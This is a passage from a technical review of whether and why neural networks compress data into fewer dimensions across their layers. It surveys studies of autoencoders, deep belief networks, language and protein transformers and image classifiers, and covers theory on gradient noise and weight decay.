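With a linear encoder, the contractive penalty is just weight decay on the encoder, as *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) notes. The derivative of a sigmoid neuron, whose activation h lies between 0 and 1, is its weight multiplied by h(1 − h). This multiplier is 0.25 at h = 0.5 but only 0.01 at h = 0.99, so sigmoid neurons can also lower the penalty by staying close to 0 or 1, even if their weights are large. The representations then gather near the corners of a cube. The local rank is low near each corner, but the images may be spread across many corners, so the participation ratio of the whole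 dataset can remain high. It is therefore useful to look beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each image. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) measured both the Jacobian's singular values and how much the encoder shrank the distance between points farther apart.

### Several linear layers in a row

Gradient descent can also favour few dimensions without noise or penalties. Suppose a network contains N linear layers in a row. Together they act as a single matrix, the product of the N weight matrices, and a single layer could represent the same functions. But the product learns differently. Let x be one of its singular values, and suppose each layer contributes an equal share, x^(1/N). A small change in one layer reaches the output only after multiplication by the shares of the other N − 1 layers, which is x^(1−1/N). The gradient for that layer contains the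 same multiplier, so it enters twice. Adding up the N layers gives

growth rate of x ∝ N · x^(2−2/N),

multiplied by how much the error would fall if x grew.

For a single layer the exponent is 0, and large and small singular values grow equally fast if they reduce the error equally. With two layers, a singular value of 0.1 grows ten times as fast as one of 0.01. With twelve layers it grows 68 times as fast. Sun, Thilak and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop in which the largest singular value grows until the network reconstructs the data well along its direction, and then the next one starts to grow quickly. They suggest that new directions stop appearing once the remaining errors no longer point the same way from one training step to the next, as with random noise.

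The Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder uses this effect. Jing and colleagues inserted square weight matrices between the encoder and the decoder, each with as many rows and columns as the code has numbers. After training, these matrices can be multiplied into the encoder, so the finished network has its original size. They first tested it on pictures of coloured squares and circles that varied in seven ways: three for colour, two for position, one for size and one for shape. The code had 32 numbers, but with two inserted layers, the covariance matrix of the codes had close to seven non-zero singular values, while penalties on the size of the code left many more.

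On MNIST, with a code of 128 numbers, the rank depended strongly on the number of inserted layers. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike.

| Inserted linear layers | Rank of the code (width 128) | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 39 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 37.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 62.6 |

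The images improved as the rank fell to 39 and worsened as it fell further, so the method can compress too much. The rank also depended on the variance of the starting weights, and was 8 with the default variance and 66 with four times the default.

Jing and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on the codes. With 100 labelled digits, the error rate was 10.2%, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary autoencoder. With all 60,000 labels, both had an error rate of 1.9%. A variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its code, used all of the code's dimensions and had an error rate of 1.1%. A low-rank code thus helped when labels were scarce, but it was not necessary for the best result.

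The mechanism is a poor explanation for Schilling and colleagues' 2019 digit experiment. The effect disappeared when Jing and colleagues put non-linear functions between the inserted matrices, and Schilling and colleagues' deep belief network has such a function in every layer. The mechanism also requires gradients to pass through several layers at once, but each layer of the deep belief network learned separately.

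Ordinary autoencoders without the additional layers did not compress in this way. Sun and colleagues found that the code of a standard MNIST autoencoder kept its full rank of 128, where rank counts every singular value above 1% of the largest. This is evidence against a general hidden tendency to compress, but a count with such a low threshold can miss substantial compression. For example, if eight singular values of the covariance matrix were equal and the other 120 were 2% as large, the rank would be 128 but the participation ratio only 13.

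They mainly wanted to avoid choosing the number of inserted layers. They started the matrices as scaled rotations and trained them faster than the rest of the network. On artificial data of rank 8, the rank of the code settled at 8. On CIFAR-10, classification worked best with a rank between 20 and 35, while image generation worked best with all 128 dimensions. How much compression is useful therefore depends on the task as well as the data.

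Linear layers and weight decay work best together. In the experiment with five-dimensional data, Zeng and colleagues used both, and every singular value after the fifth fell to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error. This may be because, in their analysis of the linear case, additional layers speed up the approach to a low-rank solution, but some unnecessary directions never shrink without weight decay.

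### Compression that depends on when training stops

A wide autoencoder can also have a low dimension simply because it hasn't finished learning. In a linear autoencoder with small, equal starting weights in the encoder and decoder, and no noise or penalty, the factor w for a component of variance v grows at a rate proportional to

v · w(1 − w).

A component with a tenth of the variance therefore takes ten times as long to learn. In the example with ten strong and ninety weak directions, suppose every factor starts at 0.01. When the strong directions reach 0.99, the weak ones have only reached 0.025. By then, the hidden layer's participation ratio has fallen from 33 to about 10. If training continues ten times as long, the weak directions catch up and the participation ratio returns to 33. Whether the network appears to compress therefore depends on when the researcher stops training it.

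Shenk and colleagues found that the code layer of their convolutional autoencoder came to use more dimensions during training. As reconstruction error on validation images fell, the layer needed more principal components to explain 99% of its variance.

In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) also found that autoencoders learn broad features before details. They used the Ising model, a model of a magnet in which each site on a grid points up or down and neighbours tend to align. Their networks first learned the magnetisation, the average over the whole grid, and later the energy, which depends on the alignment of neighbours. Deep networks trained at moderate or fast learning rates got stuck before learning either. The encoder and decoder layers were at least as wide as the input of 256 numbers, but the code between them was narrower. The experiment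 tracked reconstruction errors at different spatial scales, which suggest an order of learning but do not measure the dimension of the data in the wide layers.

The simple growth formula does not cover every wide autoencoder. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) varies the input dimension, code width, number of training examples and size of the starting weights together. It identifies five extreme regimes in which learning proceeds differently, so width alone does not predict how a network will learn. For non-linear autoencoders, *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (Das, Esser and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for how the encoder and decoder train when every layer except the code is very wide. It proves that the error of a finite network stays close to what these equations predict for a limited training time. But the theory assumes a code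 with a small, fixed number of dimensions, so the compression is again built in.

### Deep belief networks

In a deep belief network, the neurons themselves are noisy. Suppose a neuron switches on with probability 0.55 for one image and 0.45 for another. A single observation of the neuron identifies the right image only 55% of the time. Contrastive divergence reconstructs the input from such single observations, so a weak signal is much more useful if many neurons carry it. Neurons that carry the same signal vary together, which lowers the participation ratio. This redundancy is a plausible source of compression, even in layers of constant width.

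The most direct evidence is older than the conjecture. Huang (2017), in *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, studied networks in which every layer has the same number of neurons. He began with random weights and no training, and calculated the participation ratio from one layer to the next, on the assumption that the layers are very wide and their neurons only weakly correlated. His result can be written as

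width / PR(next layer) = width / PR(this layer) + Υ,

where Υ is at least 1 and depends on the non-linear function. Simulations agreed closely with the theory.

If 500 uncorrelated neurons feed into such a stack, the participation ratio falls from 500 to at most 250 after one layer, 167 after two and 12 after forty. It falls because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and each further layer adds to the imbalance. The stack need not lose any information, since almost every random square matrix is invertible and so is the non-linear function that Huang used, and the intrinsic dimension stays the same.

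The effect is much weaker for data that already use few dimensions. In random layers without non-linear functions, the formula holds for any data, with Υ = 1. If the participation ratio is 20 in a layer of 500 neurons, width divided by participation ratio is 25. The next layer raises this to 26, so the participation ratio falls only to 19.2. After ten layers it is about 14. Handwritten digits, whose pixels are strongly correlated, are more like this case.

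For such redundant data, the dimension may even rise. *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks* (Zhou and Huang, 2020) allows slight correlations between the weights of different neurons. These correlations add a term to width / PR, which lowers the participation ratio further, but they also multiply the old value of width / PR by a factor that can be below 1 in early layers. With a factor of 0.9 and added terms of 1.4 in total, a width / PR of 25 would become 23.9, and the participation ratio would rise from 20 to 20.9. The theory predicts a general decline with depth but allows an early expansion.

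Huang then trained deep belief networks one layer at a time with contrastive divergence, as Schilling and colleagues later did. A restricted Boltzmann machine with random weights generated the 60,000 training examples. The participation ratio was lower in the successive layers than in the input, even when the layers were wider. During training, the ratio rose and then fell to a steady value.

So the kind of network that the conjecture describes does compress its data at constant width, as measured by the participation ratio. The cause is less clear. Even with random weights, the participation ratio falls with depth, so a decline from layer to layer does not by itself show that training compresses the data. Huang also used weight decay, which can itself remove dimensions. His artificial data had no classes like the ten digits, so the experiment can't show whether compression is related to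 class separation.

In *A random energy approach to deep learning*, Xie and Marsili (2021) used real images and compared trained networks with untrained ones, but the networks' layers narrowed from 500 neurons to 5. For each image, they found the most likely on-off pattern in every layer, and calculated the entropy of these patterns over the dataset. The entropy is log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, if all 60,000 MNIST images have different patterns, and zero if they all share one.

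In the untrained network, early layers had close to the maximum entropy because they gave almost every image its own pattern, and deep layers had close to zero because they gave nearly all images the same one. After training on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the layers' entropies were spread evenly across the whole range. After training on images with shuffled pixels, they were much like those of the untrained network. The narrowing layers explain part of the decline in entropy with depth, since five on-off neurons allow only 32 patterns, but they can't explain the difference between trained and untrained networks of the same shape.

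Before training, the random weights in the deepest layers merged almost all the images. Training kept some of them apart, which is the opposite of what the conjecture might suggest. Xie and Marsili explain this with a model from physics that assigns a random energy to each pattern. If the energies are too spread out, a few patterns dominate and the layer hardly responds to the image, and if they are too similar, the layer mostly produces noise. Information reaches the deep layers only near the boundary between these two conditions, and the trained networks were close to that boundary.

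This method would not be very informative for layers of 500 neurons, because they have so many possible patterns that nearly every image produces its own, whether or not the representation occupies few dimensions. In layers with more than about 100 neurons, even the untrained networks appeared to be near the boundary.

### Unfolding the data

In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) proposed instead that deeper layers unfold the curved surfaces on which the data lie, spreading the data out so that plausible images fill a larger share of the available space. They tested deep belief networks and contractive autoencoders. On MNIST, the deep belief network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, and the autoencoder had two of 1,000 each.

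In one test, the researchers found the midpoint between the representations of an image and one of its neighbours, then decoded it into an image. Averaging two faces in pixel space could produce two overlapping mouths, while decoding the midpoint from the second hidden layer produced a face with one mouth. In another test, they added random noise to a representation before decoding it. In both tests, a statistical model of realistic images gave higher scores to the results from deeper layers. They also generated new images by moving through a layer in small random steps. On MNIST, steps in the first layer of the deep belief network kept producing the same digit, while steps in the second produced different digits. A linear classifier also did slightly better with the deeper layers, so spreading out the data did not mix up the classes.

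A layer can unfold data while the participation ratio falls. This happens, for example, when it unwinds a tightly wound closed curve into a plain circle. Points halfway between neighbours then lie closer to the circle than they did to the original curve. Bengio and colleagues were describing the share of the available space that plausible images fill, which can grow while the space loses dimensions.

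The noise test is harder to interpret. If the representations occupy a low-dimensional region of a 1,000-dimensional layer, random noise will mostly push them out of that region. The decoded images may have stayed realistic because the representations fill more dimensions, which would count against compression. Alternatively, the decoder may have learned to discard variation outside the region, in which case the compression happens in the decoder. Measuring the participation ratio of both hidden layers and the local rank of the decoder would distinguish the two explanations.

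## How dimension changes from layer to layer in trained networks

In most trained networks that researchers have measured, the intrinsic dimension of the data rises over the early layers and falls over later ones. Many of these networks classify images or predict text instead of reconstructing their input, so they show whether compression is common outside autoencoders. The early rise counts against the claim that layers compress, and the later fall does not always come from training. An image classifier usually narrows towards its output and ends with one neuron per class, which may lower the dimension by itself. Language models are a better test because all their layers have the same width.

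### Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. For each token, the model keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, which every block updates using information from other tokens. The length of this list is called the model's width.

The newest measurements agree that dimension broadly rises and then falls. In all six models covered by *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), with widths from 768 to 2,048, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 and then fell towards the last layer, so even the peak was only 1 to 3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of larger models, with widths above 3,500, and a second peak near the end in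 OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which used image captions as input, the layers that best predicted human brain activity came after the high-dimensional phase.

The most useful controls come from an earlier study, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), which measured dimension in five models, each with 32 layers of width 4,096. The inputs were 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, each represented by its last token, the only one with information about the whole sequence. The estimator, GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, gave dimensions in the tens. In four models the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted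 from about layer 17 to layer 23.

Untrained models had no such peak. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, which preserves their frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak therefore depends on training and on meaningful text. The researchers also tracked Pythia over the course of training, using copies that its developers had saved and published. The dimension rose in every layer, and the peak became sharper. The finished model compresses its data from layer to layer after the peak, but the dimension in those later layers is still higher than it was early in training.

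Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of these profiles in Llama, Mistral and another copy of Pythia, all with a width of 4,096. They found that the last-token representations move farther apart with depth, and in early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, and both distances grow by 10, their ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05. If this happened at every point, the TwoNN estimate would rise from about 10 to about 20. In later layers the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster, which lowers the estimate again.

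The constant width can't explain this pattern, and neither can the angles between representations, whose average hardly changed from layer to layer. The representations did get longer, and the entropy of their eigenvalues rose and fell almost in step with the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. The later fall would then be compression in the linear sense, and need not mean the model has lost information. Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of these representations is zero in every layer, because texts made from a finite vocabulary can only produce separate points.

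### A peak and a valley in the same layers

Other measurements of language models show a valley around the middle layers, which seems to contradict the peak. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of the eigenvalue shares for the representations of all the tokens in one prompt, as for the effective rank, but without first subtracting each neuron's average. This prompt entropy fell in the middle layers of models that predict the next token. It changed less in models such as BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Transformers that generate images piece by piece also had the valley, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training task rather than the type of data.

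The peak and the valley can exist together because the valley is measured across the tokens within one prompt, while the peak is measured across the last tokens of many prompts. If a layer moved all the tokens of each prompt to one point, with a different point for every prompt, the effective rank within each prompt would be 1, but the dimension across prompts could still be high. A fall in prompt entropy is therefore not evidence that the model has compressed the dataset.

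Prompt entropy can also be low because one token's representation is much longer than the rest. If 512 tokens have perpendicular representations of equal length, the effective rank is 512. If one of them becomes 100 times as long as the others, the effective rank drops to about 1.6, although the other 511 have not changed. Measuring the entropy again without the longest representation would show whether it causes the valley.

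*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tracked prompt entropy in Pythia over training, using prompts of 512 random tokens. Early in training, the entropy was the same in all layers. As training continued, it fell increasingly in the layers near the end. Training therefore compressed the representations within random prompts at constant width, even though the dimension across real texts rose.

### A bottleneck without a narrow layer

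The transformers that come closest to the conjecture work on proteins. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studies ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Like autoencoders, these models must recover details of their input and need no labels. Layer width is constant within each model and ranges from 480 to 2,560 across the models studied. The researchers averaged each protein's representations over all positions in its sequence to get one point per protein.

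The TwoNN estimate rose in the first third of the network, to about 20, 25 and 32 in the models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three and stayed there for more than half of the layers, before rising almost to its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues compare the last layers to the decoder of an autoencoder. The low-dimensional layers before them are as wide as all the others, so this bottleneck is a result of training.

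The training history supports this. In the 650-million-parameter model, the early peak formed first, while the deeper layers still looked like those of an untrained network. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of 500,000, the dimension of these deeper layers fell substantially while their width stayed constant. Training did not produce such a fall in Pythia. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because averaging over positions removes details that a single token might keep.

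The compression happens over a fairly short stretch of layers, and the low-dimensional layers that follow mostly preserve its result. In the larger models, consecutive layers in this low-dimensional part of the network share over 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours, compared with about half in the first 40% of the layers.

Image GPT, a transformer that predicts an image one colour value at a time, has a weaker bottleneck. In the largest version, the dimension was the same at every layer before training. After training, it peaked at 32, fell to 22 about 40% of the way through the network, and then rose to a second, lower peak. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, so the true drop may be larger.

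### Image classifiers

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports that training lowered the effective rank of layers in fully connected classifiers on MNIST and residual classifiers on CIFAR-10. (Residual networks, or ResNets, add each block's input to its output.) Larger networks often compressed more, and most layers of a ResNet ended with an effective rank near zero. The rank can be this low because it is a smoothed count that also depends on the size of the weights. A participation ratio can't fall below 1, so the two measures can't be compared directly.

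*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, by Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), is the source of the standard profile of intrinsic dimension across layers. They applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaging the results across categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily. In a separate measurement on about 2,000 images from all categories, the last hidden layer had a dimension between 12 and 25, and networks with lower values classified new images better.

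These networks are convolutional, meaning that small filters scan the image for local patterns. Their layers vary greatly in width. In one version of VGG-16, the input has 150,528 numbers, the first measured layer has 802,816 neurons and the last hidden layer has 4,096. The estimated dimension kept rising after the width had begun to fall, so it does not simply follow the width. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimated dimension stayed almost flat across the layers. Training raised it considerably in the intermediate layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

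Ansuini and colleagues also used a linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. Its profile across layers was similar in trained and untrained networks, so the architecture largely accounts for its shape, whereas training largely accounts for the shape of the TwoNN profile. In the last hidden layer of the trained VGG-16, the linear measure gave about 200 dimensions and TwoNN about 18, from which they conclude that the data lie on a strongly curved surface.

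The ten output neurons of a digit classifier do not by themselves make the dimension fall either. Ansuini and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST with the correct labels and with randomly shuffled ones. The dimension decreased steadily with the correct labels, but with the shuffled ones it grew in the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum that the output layer allows.

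The profile also depends on the data. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) shows that dimension rises and then falls for ImageNet in a 152-layer ResNet, but is almost constant and much lower for MNIST. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six convolutional networks on four datasets of everyday images and seven of medical scans, each time to distinguish two classes. They estimated dimension with a relative of TwoNN that uses 20 neighbours.

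| Images | Average peak dimension | Average position of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (4 datasets) | 29 | 57% of the way through |
| Medical scans (7 datasets) | 21 | 35% of the way through |

Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, so the network can start compressing sooner. The individual results support this less clearly than the averages. Dimension peaked 40% of the way through the network for ImageNet, the same as for three of the medical collections. The later average for everyday images comes mostly from CIFAR-10 (65%) and a collection of house numbers (77%). The researchers enlarged the small pictures in both to 224 by 224 pixels, which might delay the peak because each filter then sees a smaller part of the object. The evidence is firmer that the peak dimension was about twice that of the original images and correlated with it at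 0.89. How far a network expands its data thus seems to depend largely on the data.

### Before and after training

Recanatesi and colleagues measured two networks before and after training. They kept the width as constant as they could, but pooling layers, which merge the values of neighbouring positions, still reduced it. Their convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST took 784 inputs, and its successive widths were 25,088, 6,272, 1,568, 288, 64 and 10. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 took 3,072 inputs, and its width fell from 16,384 to 10.

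At the smallest distances, training slightly raised the dimension in early layers and clearly lowered it in the final ones. At typical distances along the surface, the Fashion-MNIST network changed in the same way, but in the ResNet training raised the dimension in every layer. Dimension in the ResNet still rose and then fell from layer to layer, so its final layers had fewer dimensions than its middle layers even though training had raised the dimension of both.

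The dimension changed from layer to layer in the untrained networks, unlike in the untrained VGG-16. At the smallest distances, convolutional layers tended to raise it and fully connected layers tended to lower it. Measuring only trained networks would therefore have made some effects of layer type look like effects of training.

Within a layer, the weights and the non-linear function often changed the estimated dimension in opposite directions. The weight matrices caused most of the compression, while the rectified linear function multiplied the estimate by 1.16 on average, with a spread of 0.19. Six such functions in a row would multiply it by about 2.4 if the weights left it unchanged. No such layer can raise the true intrinsic dimension, so the increase must reflect a change at the distances the estimator uses.

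Recanatesi and colleagues also doubled the width of the Fashion-MNIST network's intermediate layers, and the dimensions hardly changed. They then trained a fully connected network with seven layers of 200 neurons. The first layer started with random weights, and each later layer started by copying the previous layer's output. Rectified linear units leave such a copy unchanged because their activations are never negative, so all the layers had the same dimension before training. After training, the dimension fell with depth, and it fell more when they added noise to the weights. Neither the width nor random starting weights can explain this decline. But the network learned from labels, so the experiment doesn't show that layers trained without labels would do the same.

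### Rank that falls without training

Some measures fall with depth in any network. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the rank of the Jacobian of everything from the input up to a given layer. By the chain rule, adding layer k gives

J(layers 1 to k) = J(layer k) · J(layers 1 to k − 1).

The rank of a product of two matrices cannot be higher than the rank of either one. Later layers cannot restore a direction of change that an earlier layer removed, so the rank of the product can only stay the same or fall with each layer.

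Because the full Jacobian of a large network is too big to compute, Feng and colleagues varied only a central patch of 16 by 16 pixels. They found that rank fell through the layers of two ResNets, two image transformers and two networks that mix information between image patches with fully connected layers. They counted a singular value as zero if it was less than about one ten-thousandth of the largest, so some of the directions counted as lost may still have carried a very weak signal.

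The control network in Feng and colleagues' study had 50 linear layers of 1,000 neurons each, with random weights. Its rank also fell roughly exponentially, which agrees with Huang's finding that the participation ratio falls in random layers of constant width. Feng and colleagues note that the trained networks closely resemble this random one. So although rank does fall in trained networks, this does not show that training causes layers to compress.

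They also asked how many principal components of the final hidden layer a classifier needs to keep 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Width of the final hidden layer | Components needed | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 | 51% |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 | 45% |
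| ViT-T | 192 | 109 | 57% |

ResNet-50's share is low mostly because the network is wider, since ResNet-18 needs a similar number of components. Four of the six networks use around half of the available directions, far more than the 1 to 3% suggested by estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models. A layer can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still need many linear directions to function.

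### Why early expansion does not rule out compression

Ansuini and colleagues propose that dimension rises in the early layers because networks remove irrelevant variation that dominates the input. To test this, they changed the brightness of each MNIST image by a random amount, which lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A small network that had shown no initial rise on the original digits then showed the typical rise and fall, and still classified about 98% of the images correctly.

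Random brightness lowers the estimated dimension, even though it adds a variable to the data, because it stretches the images out along a single direction and an image's nearest neighbours are then mainly those of similar brightness. If the first layers remove the brightness, the data lose a variable, but the other differences between digits affect the estimate again and it rises. The estimated dimension can therefore increase while information is lost. The experiment does not show that this happens in the ImageNet networks, where the irrelevant variation is unknown.

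Trained networks commonly lower the intrinsic dimension over some of their later layers, and the protein models and the 200-neuron network show that training can cause this at constant width. But early layers often expand the data, and training raised the dimension throughout Pythia, so compression is not a general property of layers.

For handwritten digits, the data in the original conjecture, the dimension fell steadily in one set of experiments with classifiers, stayed almost constant in another, and peaked at about 14 near the middle of the network in a third. Unlike these classifiers, Schilling and colleagues' deep belief network was trained one layer at a time without labels, so these results do not show how the dimension would change across its 40 layers.

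## Why training lowers the dimension of hidden layers

Noise in the training steps could make a layer use fewer dimensions than it has room for. So could training's tendency to favour small weights, which arises either from an explicit penalty or as a side effect of the loss. Both explanations have mathematical support, but most of the proofs assume conditions that real networks meet only roughly, such as enormous depth or a perfect solution to the training problem.

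### Noise in the training steps

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples, so the step differs somewhat from the one the full dataset would give. Recanatesi and colleagues worked out how this noise affects a network with one hidden layer. Let h be the hidden representation of an input, W the output weights and y the target, so that the squared error is ‖y − Wh‖². They model the noise as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s, one added to each output weight. If E is the table of these numbers, the error becomes

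‖y − (W + E)h‖² = ‖y − Wh‖² − 2(y − Wh)·(Eh) + ‖Eh‖².

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. Each entry of Eh adds up the activations, multiplied by independent noise, so its average square is s‖h‖². Summed over the training examples, the noise therefore adds

s · Σ‖h‖² = s · Tr(C), where C = Σ hhᵀ,

to the loss for each output neuron. C is the second-moment matrix of the hidden layer, which resembles the covariance matrix but without subtracting the averages. Its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the layer's total squared activity, so noisy weights have the same effect as a penalty on activity.

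This penalty completely removes activity in some directions. If part of h lies in a direction that W maps to zero, that part does not reduce the error but still adds to the penalty, so the loss is lowest when that part is zero. In a layer of 200 neurons with ten outputs, the outputs depend on at most ten directions, so activity in the other 190 should shrink to zero. For a hidden layer without a non-linear function, Recanatesi and colleagues prove that the best first-layer weights, given W, remove all activity in the directions that W maps to zero.

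Rectified linear units weaken the result because their activations can't be negative. Suppose the output is the difference between two neurons' activations, h₁ − h₂. Without a non-linear function, the smallest activations that give an output of y are (y/2, −y/2), so all the representations lie on one line. With rectified linear units, they are (y, 0) for positive y and (0, −y) for negative y. These representations lie along two perpendicular axes, so the penalty no longer removes the second dimension.

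Recanatesi and colleagues tested this theory on the seven-layer network of constant width and found that adding noise to the weights strengthened the compression, even when the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005. This noise was independent between weights, as the theory assumes, but real gradient noise is correlated between them. Real gradient noise also disappears if the network fits every example exactly, because every batch then gives a gradient of zero. Varying the batch size is a more direct test, since smaller batches make the real noise stronger. Recanatesi and colleagues report that smaller batches led to more compression, but they don't show the data.

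The theory predicts less compression in an autoencoder than in a classifier. A classifier needs ten outputs for ten digits, whereas an autoencoder has as many outputs as inputs. Its output weights may respond to every direction in the hidden layer, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect the noise to remove any direction completely.

### Weight decay in deep networks

Weight decay favours functions that a network can compute with small weights, and depth determines which functions these are. In a linear network of L layers, producing a singular value s in the overall matrix takes the smallest sum of squared weights when each layer contributes a factor of s^(1/L). This singular direction then adds s^(2/L) to each layer's sum of squared weights.

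| Number of layers | Cost per layer, s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Making a direction a hundred times weaker cuts its weight penalty by 99% with two layers but by only 17% with 50, so the main way to reduce the penalty in a deep network is to remove the direction. As the depth grows, the penalty per layer approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix.

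Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extends this argument to non-linear networks. He defines the bottleneck rank of a function f as the smallest k for which one can write

f(x) = h(g(x)),

where g turns the input into k numbers and h turns these numbers into the output. Both must be continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces. A function that depends only on the total amount of ink in an image has a bottleneck rank of 1, however many pixels the image has.

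A deep network can compute such a function by using its first few layers to compute g, its last few to compute h, and all the layers in between to pass on the k numbers unchanged. Passing on one number takes a weight of 1, so each middle layer adds k to the network's sum of squared weights. The amount added by the first and last few layers doesn't grow with depth, so in a very deep network the middle layers account for almost all of the sum. If a 40-layer autoencoder with 500 neurons per layer copied all its activations from layer to layer, its squared weights would sum to about 20,000. If 20 dimensions were enough to reconstruct the data, the squared weights in the middle layers would sum to at most 800.

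Jacot proves that, as depth goes to infinity, the smallest possible cost per layer is at least the Jacobian rank (the largest rank of the function's Jacobian at any input) and at most the bottleneck rank. He conjectures that it equals the bottleneck rank. The two ranks can differ, for example when a network has to reproduce points on a circle. The Jacobian rank is then 1, because one number is enough to describe a small movement along the circle. The bottleneck rank is 2, because no continuous function can map the whole circle into one dimension without sending some different points to the same value.

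The experiments show the predicted structure. Jacot trained a network with 13 layers of 100 neurons on 500 examples of a function that maps 50 numbers to 50 numbers and has bottleneck rank 4. The activations varied along many directions near the input and output but only about four in the middle. The non-linear activation function also had almost no effect in the middle layers, as expected if those layers mostly pass their input on.

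Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, proves that this structure must appear under certain conditions. If the sum of the squared weights is close to its minimum, almost every weight matrix has k singular values near 1, and the rest shrink towards zero as the depth grows. Proving that the activations also have about k dimensions requires a limit on the output's sensitivity to small changes in the weights. Training with a large learning rate encourages low sensitivity, because a more sensitive solution would be unstable. The theorem allows more than one bottleneck, and a few layers may remain high-dimensional. The activations in the bottleneck lie close to a flat k-dimensional slice, so the theory predicts a low linear dimension as well as a low intrinsic one.

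### Few dimensions or smooth functions

On its own, this preference for low rank could lead to a solution with a lower rank than the true function. A network can fit any finite training set with a bottleneck rank of 1 by placing the inputs at different points on a line and then bending the line through every target. Jacot shows that for a fixed training set and a large enough depth, the solution with the smallest loss is approximately of this kind, whatever the rank of the true function.

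Such a function has to be very steep. If the targets fill a two-dimensional region, the shortest path through 10,000 of them is about ten times as long as the path through 100. Jacot's second paper expresses the trade-off as

smallest cost ≈ (number of layers) × (rank) + (irregularity).

The irregularity term is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values, so it rises when the function stretches small differences between inputs. Greater depth puts more weight on the rank, while more data makes a function of too low a rank more irregular. Because the term depends on this stretching only through its logarithm, the number of examples needed to prevent a solution of too low a rank grows exponentially with depth.

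Jacot often saw gradient descent fit the data with too high a rank, but never with too low a rank. He suggests that the steep solutions are too unstable for gradient descent to settle in. On artificial data with a true rank of 2, deeper networks found solutions of lower rank, but beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero. Among networks that found the same rank, each extra layer increased the sum of the squared weights by about that rank, as the formula predicts.

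The argument also applies to autoencoders. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface that g can flatten and h can restore, the lowest-rank function that reproduces the data has rank k. Near each data point, this function must preserve movements along the surface and cancel movements off it, which removes noise. In Jacot's experiments, a deep autoencoder trained with weight decay cleaned up noisy MNIST digits, although it was not trained with noise. When the data were points along a curve in the plane, a deep autoencoder moved stray inputs back to the curve, but a shallow one did not.

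The theory comes closest to the 2019 conjecture here, because it explains why an autoencoder with wide layers would compress. But it describes the smallest-weight solution in a very deep network, and training may not find that solution. Weight decay alone did not flatten the five-dimensional data in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. The effect of depth also does not apply to the 2019 network, because its layers learned separately and no single penalty acted on all of them.

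### What the local-rank theorems guarantee

Small weights can also lead to low rank without an explicit penalty. When a classifier trains with a logistic loss, its weights keep growing even after it labels every example correctly. Their relative sizes settle, however, and tend towards those of a solution that separates the classes with small weights overall.

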